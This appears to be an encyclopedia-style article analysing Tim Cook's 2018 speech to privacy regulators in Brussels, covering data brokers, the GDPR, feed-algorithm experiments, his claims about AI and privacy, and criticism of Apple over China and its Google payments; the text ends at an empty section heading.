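# Tim Cook's 2018 Brussels speech on privacy, the "data-industrial complex" and AI

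## How Apple's chief executive came to address privacy regulators

On 24 October 2018, Tim Cook, then chief executive of Apple, gave the keynote at the annual conference of the world's privacy regulators, held in the European Parliament in Brussels. He attacked the trade in personal data as a "data industrial complex", praised the European Union's new data protection law, and called for a comprehensive federal privacy law in the United States. He also said that people could have both great artificial intelligence and great privacy.

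The conference "normally attracts little attention", Chan (2018) reported for the Associated Press in *Apple CEO backs privacy laws, warns data being 'weaponized'*. In 2018 it met in Brussels, where EU officials were tightening their rules for technology companies, after months of scandal over Facebook and Google users' data. Cook came in person, while Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai sent short video messages. Hundreds of privacy officials from more than 70 countries applauded when Cook backed a US privacy law.

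Cook joined Apple in 1998, later became chief operating officer, and was made chief executive in August 2011, when co-founder Steve Jobs resigned because of failing health. Apple (2026) announced in April 2026 that John Ternus, its head of hardware engineering, would succeed Cook. Ternus took over on 1 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026). Cook is now executive chairman of the board, and his duties still include the kind of work he did in Brussels, which Apple describes as "engaging with policymakers around the world".

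### The conference and its theme

The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC), later renamed the Global Privacy Assembly, brings together the public authorities that enforce data protection law. Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), hosted the Brussels meeting. His office checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data and advises them on new legislation. The public part of the meeting was titled "Debating Ethics: Dignity and Respect in Data Driven Life".

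Regulators ordinarily ask whether an organisation has obeyed the law, but the EDPS promised a conversation about right and wrong in how people make and use digital technology. Its announcement of Cook's keynote, *Apple CEO Tim Cook joins stellar line-up* (2018), also quoted Buttarelli on "technology serving humankind". He opened the conference by saying "Put Dignity Back Into Digital", according to EPIC's *Tim Cook Calls for "Comprehensive" Federal Privacy Law*. On that view, a company can comply with the letter of the law and still fail to treat people with respect.

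The speakers included Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web; the philosopher Anita Allen; the computer scientist and critic Jaron Lanier; and the presidents of the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights. Buttarelli said he wanted Cook to speak because Cook led "a company which has taken a clear privacy position". He already knew Cook's views when he chose him, which makes the warm reception less surprising.

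### Two business models

Cook's position rests on a contrast between two ways of making money. Facebook and Google give most of their services away and make most of their money from targeted advertising. An advertiser describes the people it wants to reach, say new parents in Lyon who have been looking at prams, and pays the platform to show them an advertisement. The Daily Herald's *Giving up your data for better services is 'a bunch of bunk'* describes this model as selling the ability to target users. The platform can do this without giving the advertiser anybody's name. The more the platform knows about each user, the narrower the groups it can offer and the more an advertiser will pay, so it always has a reason to collect more data.

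Apple earns most of its money from selling iPhones and other devices, so it loses comparatively little by leaving its users' data alone. But buyers pay more for the device. Morris (2018) pointed out in *Tim Cook's Duke Commencement Speech Emphasizes Tech Privacy* that Amazon's Fire tablets cost less than half as much as an iPad, in part because targeted advertising subsidises many of them. Morris feared a future in which only some people can afford to escape tracking.

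The contrast is one of degree, because Apple also sells services such as music and online storage. Apple reported that its services business had grown to more than US$100 billion by 2026, compared with total company revenue of about US$416 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. A music service could earn money by profiling its listeners for advertisers. VICE News reported after interviewing Cook that Apple Music chooses not to do this, while competitors such as Spotify and Pandora do.

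### How scraps of data become a profile

A personal profile is a lasting record about one identifiable person, built from many separate pieces of data. For example, a woman's supermarket loyalty card records that she bought vitamins and unscented lotion, a weather app on her phone logs an hour at a clinic, and a property website stores her search for a flat with a second bedroom. None of these facts is worth hiding on its own. But if all three companies know her email address or phone number, a fourth company can use it to combine the records without her involvement. Combining them causes the harm, because the resulting file suggests that she is pregnant, perhaps before she has told her family.

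Christl and Spiekermann's *Networks Of Control* describes the data broker Datalogix, which drew on census data, property records and other sources covering more than 110 million American households. Datalogix sorted people into over 1,800 segments by their purchases, demographics and finances. In 2012 it became one of the first brokers to work with Facebook, so that advertisers could target users by their purchases in shops as well as their behaviour online.

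The EU responded to such practices with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Organisations must be able to justify collecting or using personal data. People can demand to see the data an organisation holds about them, have it deleted, and object to its use. Regulators can fine companies in proportion to their revenue, which could mean billions of dollars for the largest firms. Meyer (2018), in *Apple CEO Tim Cook Slams Tech's 'Data Industrial Complex' Again*, reminded American readers that the regulation also made the rules more predictable for businesses by replacing differing national rules with a common set.

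One of its principles, data minimisation, matters especially for Cook's case. It requires an organisation to collect no more personal data than its stated purpose needs. A shop that posts a parcel, for example, needs an address but not a date of birth. Rights of access and deletion help a person after a company has built a file on them, while minimisation limits the data available to build one.

### From consent to regulation

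Apple's public position on privacy predates Cook's time as chief executive, and it changed considerably before his Brussels speech. At the D8 technology conference in 2010, the journalist Walt Mossberg began to ask whether moving services to remote servers inevitably weakened privacy. Steve Jobs interrupted to say that privacy "means people know what they're signing up for", in plain English, and repeatedly (Gruber, 2018). He said companies should ask users every time, until the users tell them to stop. Reisinger (2018) recalled in *Steve Jobs Talked About the Importance of Privacy* that Mark Zuckerberg was at the event. Jobs's standard was informed consent. It set no limit on how much a company could collect from people who agreed, and Jobs expected some of them to want to share a lot.

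Cook went further in June 2015, speaking by remote link at a Washington event of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit that gave him its Champion of Freedom award that year. He said prominent Silicon Valley companies were "gobbling up everything they can learn about you" to make money from it. He did not name them, but Smith (2015), in *Apple's Tim Cook launches blistering attack on Facebook and Google*, did. This time he faulted the business model itself, whatever users had agreed to. He still looked to the market for a remedy, predicting that "some day, customers will see this for what it is". In the same speech he defended encryption against officials in Washington who wanted it removed from Apple's products, arguing that criminals would keep using it anyway.

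In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get past the passcode on an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple refused, arguing that a tool for opening one phone would endanger the others. The government dropped the case in March after an outside party got into the phone, so no higher court decided whether Apple could be forced to help. The dispute was about government access to data, not advertising, but it gave Apple a reputation for defending privacy even at some disadvantage to itself.

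The argument extended to AI in the same year. PhoneArena's *AI is incompatible with the Apple Tim Cook has built* argued that AI depends on huge amounts of data, so Apple, which boasted of gathering little, would fall behind Google, which gathered as much as it could. On an earnings call in October 2016, Cook called the choice between privacy and AI "a false tradeoff", as MacRumors' *'We Don't Buy' the Need to Give Up Privacy for AI* (2016) reported. The evidence at the time was mixed. MIT Technology Review's *How to Read Between the Lines of Tim Cook's Epic Interview* judged that public AI systems from Google and Amazon had outpaced Apple's and that rival products already had some of Apple's new features, but it gave Apple the edge on privacy because Apple's latest AI processing ran on the user's own device.

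### The scandals of 2018

In March 2018, press reports revealed how Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling company that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, had obtained data from Facebook. *Facebook's Surveillance Machine* (Tufekci, 2018) described the method. In 2014 the company offered Americans a dollar or two to install a personality quiz, and about 270,000 accepted. The app collected data on them and their Facebook friends. Early reports put the number of profiles at 50 million; the later figure, given in Truthdig's *Big Brother Is Programming Us*, was 87 million users, or about 320 for every person who took the quiz. The company then merged the data with other sources to profile between 30 and 50 million American voters. Almost none of these voters had taken the quiz. A friend's click had been treated as their consent, which broke Jobs's rule of asking people in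 plain English.

Cook responded within days. Fortune (2018) quoted him as saying on 24 March that the situation was "so dire" that "some well-crafted regulation is necessary". He also said nobody should be able to know what a person had browsed for years, or who their contacts' contacts were. Four days later he told the news site Recode and the broadcaster MSNBC that Apple was "not going to traffic in your personal life". Vanian (2018), in *Apple CEO Tim Cook Criticizes Facebook's Approach to Privacy*, read this as a rebuke to Facebook. According to a later article in Fortune (2018), Cook still called self-regulation the best kind in that interview, but added "we're beyond that here". In 2015 he had trusted customers to see through the free services, but he no longer expected that to be enough.

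On 13 May 2018 Cook told graduates of Duke University, where he had taken his MBA, that Apple rejected the "excuse" that getting the most out of technology means trading away privacy, and that it collected as little of their data as possible. He was describing data minimisation, though he did not use the term. The GDPR took effect twelve days later, and California then passed a privacy law with similar rights, due to apply by 2020. Companies began to fear a patchwork of state rules, and in September Apple, Google, Amazon and Twitter all pressed for a national law. By the time Cook spoke in Brussels, the big companies therefore agreed that there should be some federal law but differed over how strict it should be.

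At the end of September Facebook disclosed the largest security breach in its history, which it then estimated had affected 50 million users. Ireland's regulator, the lead authority for many American technology firms in the EU, opened an investigation that became the first big test of the GDPR. In October Google said it would close its social network Google+, after revealing a flaw that could have exposed the personal information of up to half a million people. Both were security failures, whereas Cambridge Analytica had exploited the access that Facebook's design gave outside apps. Cook's complaint about the data trade fits the Cambridge Analytica affair best, while the other two cases support the narrower point that a large store of personal data is dangerous even when its owner means no harm.

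Cook made that point in an interview with VICE News that aired on 2 October. He said a breach like Facebook's would not happen at Apple because Apple built no detailed profiles and the data stayed locked on iPhones, where Apple could not read it. This was too sweeping, because he said in the same interview that Apple held the encryption keys to its Chinese customers' data in iCloud, its online storage service. At least some customers' data was therefore also stored on servers.

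The interviewer also raised the complaint that Apple's restraint was holding back its voice assistant, Siri, against rivals Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant. Cook answered that some companies want people to believe they must take "all of your data" to improve a service, and called that claim "a bunch of bunk". Meyer (2018), in *'It's a Bunch of Bunk.'*, contrasted this with the general view that more data makes systems smarter, though the techniques matter too. Both views can be right, since a system may improve with more data without needing everything about everyone. Meyer pointed to Apple's use of differential privacy, which adds measured random noise to the data users send, so that a company can learn how users behave as a group while each person's contribution stays deniable. Cook also told VICE News that he was "not a pro-regulation kind of person", but that the free market had failed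 to produce a good result on privacy and government had to step in.

In the week before the speech, Apple gave users in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand a tool for downloading the personal data it holds about them. Europeans already had the tool because of the GDPR. Then on 21 October, in Berlin, Cook previewed his message. "I'm a big fan of the GDPR", he said, according to Daily Sabah (2018), and he wanted the United States and many other countries to follow Europe and go beyond it.

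### Where the phrase came from

Cook had not used the phrase "data-industrial complex" in any of these reported remarks. Meyer's headline on the day of the speech describes him as attacking it "again", but the article cites no earlier use of the phrase, and "again" better fits his attacks on other technology companies, which were not new. The trade site Information Security Buzz, in its *Ecurity Industry Reaction To Tim Cook And The "Data Industrial Complex* (2018), credited him with coining the phrase.

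Cook's phrase "data-industrial complex" is modelled on the "military-industrial complex", President Dwight Eisenhower's term for the joint weight of the armed forces and the arms industry in public life. Eisenhower warned Americans against its influence in his farewell address of January 1961, and SiliconANGLE's *In call for new privacy laws, Apple's Tim Cook slams 'data-industrial complex'* (2018) noted the parallel at the time. Others had adapted Eisenhower's words to data before Cook. After Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, Truthout asked about a "security-digital complex", and Sanchez (2014), in *Snowden showed us just how big the panopticon really was*, wrote of a "surveillance industrial complex".

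The nearest forerunner is Shoshana Zuboff, the scholar who later wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. In *The New Military-Informational Complex and What You Should Wear*, Zuboff described a "military-informational complex" that was heir to Eisenhower's and was developing techniques to "weaponize" people's data. Cook used the same verb in Brussels. It is unknown whether he or a speechwriter had read Zuboff, and the metaphor was common enough by 2018 that the similarity could be a coincidence. Zuboff's complex joined the large technology companies to the NSA and similar agencies, much as Eisenhower's had joined industry to the military, whereas Cook's phrase focuses on the companies that collect and trade data and leaves out the government.

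Cook probably did not invent the idea of a "data-industrial complex," and someone obscure may have used the exact phrase before him, but the Brussels speech is why it is associated with him. He used it again at a later conference of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, according to Axon's *Tim Cook delivers speech railing against "data industrial complex," sideloading*.

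## What the speech argued

In *Address at the 40th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners*, Cook (2018) first described the good that technology does, such as fighting disease, and then the harm. He said that platforms and algorithms "can actually magnify our worst human tendencies" and that "rogue actors and even governments" had exploited users' trust to deepen divisions and incite violence. He argued that companies combine scraps of personal data into profiles, which algorithms then use to show people increasingly extreme content. He called for governments to respond with strong privacy laws, which he said would help technology because people would trust it more.

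### From gossip to surveillance

Cook traced the problem back to 1890, when Louis Brandeis, later a US Supreme Court justice, argued for a right to privacy in a *Harvard Law Review* article written with his law partner, Samuel Warren. Cook quoted the article's complaint that gossip "has become a trade", and said that this trade had now "exploded into a Data-Industrial Complex". Brandeis and Warren were complaining about newspapers, and in the next sentence, which Cook left out, they objected to papers printing "the details of sexual relations". Cook's comparison fits the profit motive better than the injury. Newspapers hurt people by exposing them to the public, whereas data brokers usually sell what they know to other companies without making it public. Cook mainly feared that companies would know people well enough to influence them.

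Cook accurately described how the data trade works. Data brokers such as Datalogix did assemble, combine and sell scraps of data that were each "harmless enough" alone. "Taken to its extreme", Cook said, this produces an "enduring digital profile", which algorithms use to "serve up increasingly extreme content, pounding our harmless preferences into hardened convictions". In his example, a person whose favourite colour is green might read article after article about the threat from people who like orange. The official text says only that algorithms "can" serve up such content, but Cook dropped the "can" when he spoke and so presented a possibility as a general fact.

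Cook concluded, "This. Is. Surveillance". The word usually suggests a state watching suspects, but he applied it to companies watching customers. The term fits a data broker's file, which most people do not know exists, better than data people knowingly give to a service they use.

### Whether profiling hardens opinions

Cook cited no research for his claim about hardened convictions. Researchers have since tested parts of it, mostly by changing how a platform ranks posts in users' feeds. One of their main measures is affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards people who support the other party. They often record it on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

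The first large experiments, during the 2020 US election, found no such hardening. Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left others with the usual algorithm. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. But after three months their polarisation had not changed significantly.

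In a parallel experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed some people fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36% of what these people saw, compared with 54% for the control group. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that the change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They also found that extreme echo chambers were uncommon, with about a fifth of American Facebook users getting more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

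Meta altered its ordinary feed while the chronological-feed experiment was running. Around the start of November 2020, it began making 63 emergency changes to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news, according to University College Dublin's account of a later critique. For part of the experiment, the researchers were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. Switching the algorithm off also could not show how it had already affected people who had used it for years.

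Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, dealt with that problem by switching an algorithm on as well as off. For seven weeks in the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, 25% of those moved to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those moved to the algorithm also became more conservative in their policy priorities and views on the war in Ukraine. Moving people off the algorithm had no comparable effect. The researchers argue that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This may also explain why the Facebook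 experiments found no effect.

The X result only partly supports Cook. Neither switch changed affective polarisation. The algorithm also raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw, from 5.4% to 9.3%, and, to a smaller degree, the share that everyone else saw. It promoted activists from each user's own side too, but overall it tilted feeds in one political direction, whereas Cook had described an algorithm that pushes each person further in their own direction.

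The best evidence for Cook comes from an experiment by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. People felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did when the extension moved these posts down the feed, and 2.5 degrees colder when it added more of them. The researchers calculated that each effect equalled at least three years of change in American polarisation, although the margin of error for the warming ran from almost nothing to about 4 degrees.

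A longer trial found something similar. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 users between September 2024 and February 2025. Some of the rankings favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news. Together they reduced the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers' overall index of polarisation fell by only 0.03 standard deviations, though the extension used in the trial could not change what people saw on their phones.

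Cook also assumed that algorithms build on what people like. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues compared the ranked and unranked X feeds of 715 American adults. They found that the algorithm favoured posts that conflicted with users' stated values. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but the content they replied to matched less well. The researchers suspect that X's algorithm treats an angry reply as a sign of interest. The person in Cook's example who loves green might therefore see many posts praising orange because she keeps arguing with them. The study measured what people saw, not whether it changed their minds.

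All of these experiments altered the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's alone. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post also learn from the ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what there is to read. If this is right, the experiments miss part of the effect, and they didn't measure how large that part is.

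Feeds can shift opinions and feelings, but the measured effects are small and fall well short of the hardening that Cook described. None of the experiments lasted longer than six months, so they cannot rule out a larger effect over many years. They also did not test the first half of his argument, because none of them varied how much personal data the algorithm had to work with. A platform can rank posts using only what a user clicks on there, without buying data from brokers. A harmful feed is therefore a reason to change how platforms rank posts, but it does not show that the trade in personal data made the feed harmful.

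### Whether the data serves only its collectors

Cook said that stockpiles of personal data "serve only to enrich the companies that collect them". This is false because users also benefit. They get better recommendations, for example, and free services that advertising pays for, which is how Mark Zuckerberg defended Facebook's model. ICDPPC's *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which the privacy commissioners adopted the day before Cook spoke, lists personalised services, medical care and scientific research among the possible benefits of AI, and notes that AI may rely on large sets of personal data. Nyhan and colleagues could describe what all active adult Facebook users in the United States were seeing only because Facebook had kept the records. Cook said later in the speech that AI promises to learn from individuals "to benefit us all".

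A narrower claim would have been easier to defend, namely that the company holding a stockpile of personal data decides how to use it and takes the profit, while the people whose data it holds have little say. Many of the benefits also do not require a stockpile. A map app needs to know where someone is now to give directions, but it does not need to keep three years of their movements.

### The four rights and the GDPR

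Cook wanted a US federal privacy law based on four rights, each with a counterpart in the European Union's GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016).

| Right | What Cook asked for | Closest GDPR articles |
|---|---|---|
| Minimisation | Companies remove identifying details from customer data, or do not collect it | 5 (principles), 25 (data protection by design and by default) |
| Knowledge | Users always know what data a company collects and why | 13 and 14 (information for the person concerned) |
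| Access | Users can easily get a copy of their data, correct it and delete it | 15 (access), 16 (rectification), 17 (erasure), 20 (portability) |
| Security | No details, except that security is "foundational to trust" | 5 (principles), 32 (security), 33 and 34 (notice of breaches) |

Cook said companies "should challenge themselves" to collect less data, a softer standard than the GDPR, which obliges them to. Pfeifle reported in *Apple in full support of a comprehensive US privacy law* that Cook wanted companies to justify collecting and keeping data. That would be closer to the GDPR, but the transcript contains no such demand.

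The right to knowledge differs more deeply from the GDPR. Cook said it would let users "decide what collection is legitimate and what isn't". Article 6 also requires an organisation to have one of six legal grounds for using personal data, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation. A company without such a ground breaks the law even if it tells everyone exactly what it is doing. Cook was closer here to Steve Jobs's rule that people should know what they are signing up for, which he quoted with admiration in the same speech.

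Besides a legal ground, Cook left out the right to object to the use of one's data (Article 21) and the limits on important decisions that are fully automated (Article 22), such as refusing a loan. He also left out enforcement. The GDPR requires every member state to have an independent regulator, and it allows fines for the most serious violations of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. People can also sue a company for compensation.

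These omissions matter because the four rights would not necessarily stop the practices Cook had just condemned. A company could tell users about its profiling, give them copies of their files and keep the files secure, and still use those files to choose what people see. Minimisation might not prevent this either, since how much data a company needs depends on its purpose, and targeted advertising can use a great deal. Article 21 addresses the problem more directly by letting people stop a company from using their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose.

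A keynote doesn't need the detail of a draft law, and Cook may have left these things out to keep it short. Meyer understood him to want an American law similar to the GDPR. Even so, Cook was speaking to the officials who enforce privacy law, and he didn't say how the law he wanted would be enforced. The rights he proposed would do little for people if neither they nor a regulator could act when a company ignored those rights.

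Cook then answered the objection that regulation would stop technology from reaching its potential. He called this notion "destructive", because technology depends on "the full faith and confidence of the people who use it". The commissioners argued similarly in their ICDPPC declaration that safeguards build trust, which encourages people to share more data and so promotes innovation. Cook, however, wanted companies to collect less data.

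Neither Cook nor the commissioners offered evidence that distrust holds technology back. According to Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook still had 231 million monthly users in the United States in the second half of 2020, more than two years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. People may keep using a service they distrust because their friends are on it. Trust may well be a good reason to regulate, but technology companies can evidently grow very large without much of it.

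### The passage on AI

Cook discussed AI late in the speech, in about 120 words. He made three main claims, which need different kinds of support.

Cook first said that "advancing AI by collecting huge personal profiles is laziness, not efficiency". This is partly an empirical claim that developers could build equally good systems with less personal data. Developers could test this by building a system both ways, and the result would probably depend on the task. A program that recognises cats in photographs needs no profile of anyone, while one that recommends music works better with a record of what the listener has played. "Laziness" adds a moral criticism of developers who do not try to use less. But a lazy method can also be efficient, since collecting everything and sorting it out later may be cheapest for a company because other people bear the risk.

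Cook also said that AI must respect human values, including privacy, to be "truly smart". This makes more sense as a moral claim about which systems deserve praise than as a claim about ability, which would be wrong because a system can be very capable and still invade people's privacy. Cook's definition of "smart" includes respect for values, so no experiment could disprove his claim.

His last claim was that "we can achieve both great Artificial Intelligence and great privacy standards". This is a prediction about engineering, and the most important of the three claims for judging Apple's later record. It is vague, since he did not say how good "great" AI had to be or when it would arrive. He then called the combination "a responsibility", which is another moral claim, that companies ought to achieve both if they can.

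Cook gave no technical evidence for any of this. He did not mention on-device processing or differential privacy, although Apple already used both. The closest he came was an earlier remark that Apple's devices encrypt fingerprint and face data and keep it on the device. This shows that a phone can recognise its owner without sending such data to a company, but not that a company can train a leading AI system without large amounts of personal data. Near the end, he said of Apple's treatment of personal data that "if we can do it, then everyone can do it". This does not follow, because a company that depends on targeted advertising would have to give up much more than Apple does.

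In this passage, Cook objected to "huge personal profiles", not to all training data. A foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, can learn from billions of web pages without anyone building a profile of a particular person, even though the pages are full of personal details. The speech does not settle whether that is acceptable. Cook warned that "the dangers are profound" if companies get AI wrong, but he named none, and he did not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems.

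The commissioners' declaration covered much more ground. The French and Italian regulators wrote it with Giovanni Buttarelli's office, and 14 other authorities co-sponsored it. Its six principles deal with fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy by design, individual rights and bias. Like Cook, the commissioners wanted AI to respect privacy and human values, but they were also concerned with what AI systems do to people after training, such as making decisions that nobody can explain or that discriminate against a group. They wanted people to be able to refuse or at least challenge important automated decisions, a protection missing from Cook's four rights. They also called for "overall human control" of AI systems, by which they mainly meant that people should have enough information to understand and check the systems.

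The commissioners were also more cautious than Cook about the facts. Cook was confident that privacy and good AI go together, while they accepted that machine learning may rely on large sets of personal data and described the extent of the possible consequences as uncertain. They set up a permanent working group. According to ICDPPC's *Report on 2019 Activities / 2019-2021 Forward Looking Plan* (2019), its purpose was to promote understanding of the principles and respect for them.

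## How rivals, critics and lawmakers responded

About 1,000 regulators and observers heard Cook in the plenary hall, according to Pfeifle. Stolton described a standing ovation when Cook backed a federal privacy law (*Apple’s Cook Says US Should ‘Follow EU’ In Privacy Legislation*). Facebook replied the same afternoon. The official programme scheduled Zuckerberg's video for 14:20, followed by questions to Erin Egan, the company's chief privacy officer (ICDPPC, *Video message from Mark Zuckerberg, CEO, Facebook*, 2018).

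Zuckerberg defended the business model that Cook had just attacked. He said Facebook charges advertisers so that it doesn't have to charge users, and that people who have to see advertisements want relevant ones. *Apple boss takes aim at 'weaponization' of customer data* (Foo, 2018) reports that he also said Facebook was investing heavily in privacy and security even though this reduced its profits. His defence was a fair answer to Cook's claim that personal data enriches only the companies that collect it. It did not cover cases like Cambridge Analytica, where people had accepted advertising in return for a free service but had not agreed to let a friend's quiz app copy their data. Zuckerberg also told the audience "You do need to trust us", though the Cambridge Analytica scandal that year had given people reason not to.

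In a milder video, Sundar Pichai called user trust the foundation of Google's work and welcomed the momentum towards new data protection rules around the world.

Egan conceded more than Zuckerberg had. IndustryWeek's *Apple CEO Slams Silicon Valley Rivals Over Use of Data* (2018) reported her saying that because Facebook's business depends on processing people's information, "we have more to do from a privacy protection standpoint". Axios' *Facebook privacy exec backs U.S. legislation* (2018) reported that she said yes when asked whether Facebook would support an American law like the GDPR, and that a spokesperson later confirmed her answer to the site. Senior lawyers from Google and Microsoft also endorsed a federal law at the conference, according to the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

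Cook had warned that some companies would "endorse reform in public and then resist and undermine it behind closed doors". A Verge article, which MacSurfer republished as *Tim Cook wants a federal privacy law*, suggested that companies could weaken a law less secretively. Because technology companies expected regulation anyway, their best option was to support it early and steer Congress towards a mild version. Egan's answer committed Facebook to more than a mild law, since the GDPR is a demanding standard, but the company already had to meet it in Europe.

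Věra Jourová, the EU's justice commissioner, welcomed the companies' promises and hoped they would lead to a constructive debate in the United States. EPIC, which had given Cook an award in 2015, called the speech "impassioned" in a short notice and raised no objections. The philosopher Anita Allen, another speaker, was less hopeful. She told the conference that she saw "no sign that our Congress has any interest" in a comprehensive privacy law, and Congress has not yet passed one.

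### Apple in China

Alex Stamos, who had recently left as Facebook's chief security officer, criticised Cook on Twitter that day. Campbell reports in *Former Facebook security chief questions Apple's privacy double standard in China* that Stamos agreed with "almost everything" in the speech and said that Facebook, Google and Twitter should collect less data. But he argued that Apple treated its Chinese customers as less deserving of privacy than everyone else.

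Stamos criticized Apple for stopping people in China from installing certain encrypted messaging apps and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a person's online activity and help them get around censorship. He also objected to Apple moving Chinese customers' iCloud data to servers in China, run by a local partner that had an agreement with a state-owned cloud service. He wanted Apple to explain when the Chinese authorities could access this data. Apple declined to comment when Newton asked about it for *How China complicates Apple's chest-thumping about privacy* (2018).

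Cook had told VICE News that Apple held the encryption keys, but that does not establish where it kept them. In January, Cryptography Engineering's *Apple in China* (2018) had expressed doubt that Chinese police would accept having to ask Apple's California headquarters for data. If they would not, Apple would have to store the keys in China along with the data. A year later, Mathew Ingram wrote in CJR's *Tim Cook doth protest too much about privacy* (2019) that the keys were in China, so the government probably had access to whatever it wanted. Keeping the keys in China doesn't prove that the government had this access, but it does make it easier for the government to demand or seize the data.

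In 2021, The New York Times reported that Apple had "given in to escalating demands from the Chinese authorities", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Is in a Uniquely Delicate Position*. The report drew on internal Apple documents and interviews with 17 current and former employees. Apple replied that it had "never compromised the security of our users". At the time, Apple earned $55 billion in China, about a fifth of its total revenue, according to Hackett (2021).

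In his defence, Cook had said in 2017 that Apple follows the law wherever it does business and that its presence benefits local customers. Readers argued over this on the technology site OSnews in 2019. One asked whether a Chinese company that replaced Apple would protect privacy any better. Another replied that Apple could afford to leave, and that by staying it had put money ahead of its values. Chinese customers might well be worse off if Apple left, but Apple does not meet Cook's own standard in China. Meyer (2018) pointed out in *Facebook’s Former Security Chief to Apple’s Tim Cook* that on the day of the speech Cook had tweeted that the right to privacy should be protected "no matter what country you live in". The objection does not weaken Cook's case against data brokers and targeted advertising, but it shows how much he left out by concentrating on companies, since in China the main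 danger of a large store of personal data is that the state might use it.

### The money from Google

Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, the browser on every iPhone. Goldman Sachs estimated the payment at up to $9 billion for 2018. Court documents from the US government's antitrust case against Google later put it at $20 billion for 2022. Apple therefore shares in the profits Google makes from Apple customers' searches, and has since come to rely on Google for AI as well.

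Cook defended the arrangement in a television interview with Axios in November 2018. "I think their search engine is the best", he said, according to a CNBC report quoted by MacDailyNews. He pointed to Safari's private browsing and its tracker prevention, and admitted that the result was "not a perfect thing".

Those controls are useful, but tracker prevention only makes it harder for Google to follow people from one website to the next. It does not hide what they type into Google's search box. Users can switch to a search engine that doesn't track them, such as DuckDuckGo, but Google would be unlikely to pay billions of dollars to be the default if most people changed it. Pixel Envy's *Tim Cook Speaks About Privacy at ICDPPC* called the speech honest and principled but found the payment "particularly hard to reconcile" with it. Cook could reasonably have argued that customers want Google,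 but he did not explain why Apple should be paid for giving it to them.

### Whether privacy comes cheap to Apple

Natasha Singer of the New York Times said it is "much easier to be a privacy hawk" when your business does not depend on surveillance-based advertising, though she also called Cook's critique a watershed for the industry. Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, replied that being a privacy hawk also makes it easier to avoid building such a business. Both points are plausible. Apple chose its business model long before 2018, and that choice now makes Cook's position profitable.

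Ingram added that privacy regulation would hurt Apple's competitors more than Apple, and might push some of their customers towards iPhones. Newton noted that a single national law would also spare Apple a patchwork of state rules. But a broadly written law could hurt Apple too, the Verge article pointed out, by restricting the iPhone's face recognition or the health data on the Apple Watch. Cook could be right whatever his motives, but they are a good reason to check whether the rules he favoured would burden Apple at all.

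In an essay for The Atlantic, republished by Nextgov as *Apple’s Empty Grandstanding About Privacy* (2019), Ian Bogost argued that Apple could already restrain the companies Cook condemned, because it decides which apps can run on an iPhone. In January 2019 the news site TechCrunch revealed that Facebook was paying people, some as young as 13, to install an app that collected their private messages, photos and emails. Facebook had distributed the app using a certificate meant for apps used by its employees. Apple revoked the certificate, which disabled Facebook's internal apps, but left Facebook's public apps in the App Store.

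Bogost thought this showed Apple enforcing a contract, with privacy as a side effect. He wanted Apple to use app review against data-hungry business models and, if necessary, ban the companies behind them. He granted that Apple's own policies were considerably better than its competitors'. But a ban on Facebook or Google apps would have let one company take away services that hundreds of millions of people had chosen. Two years later, Apple took a middle course and began requiring apps to ask users for permission to track them.

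### From asking for laws to changing the iPhone

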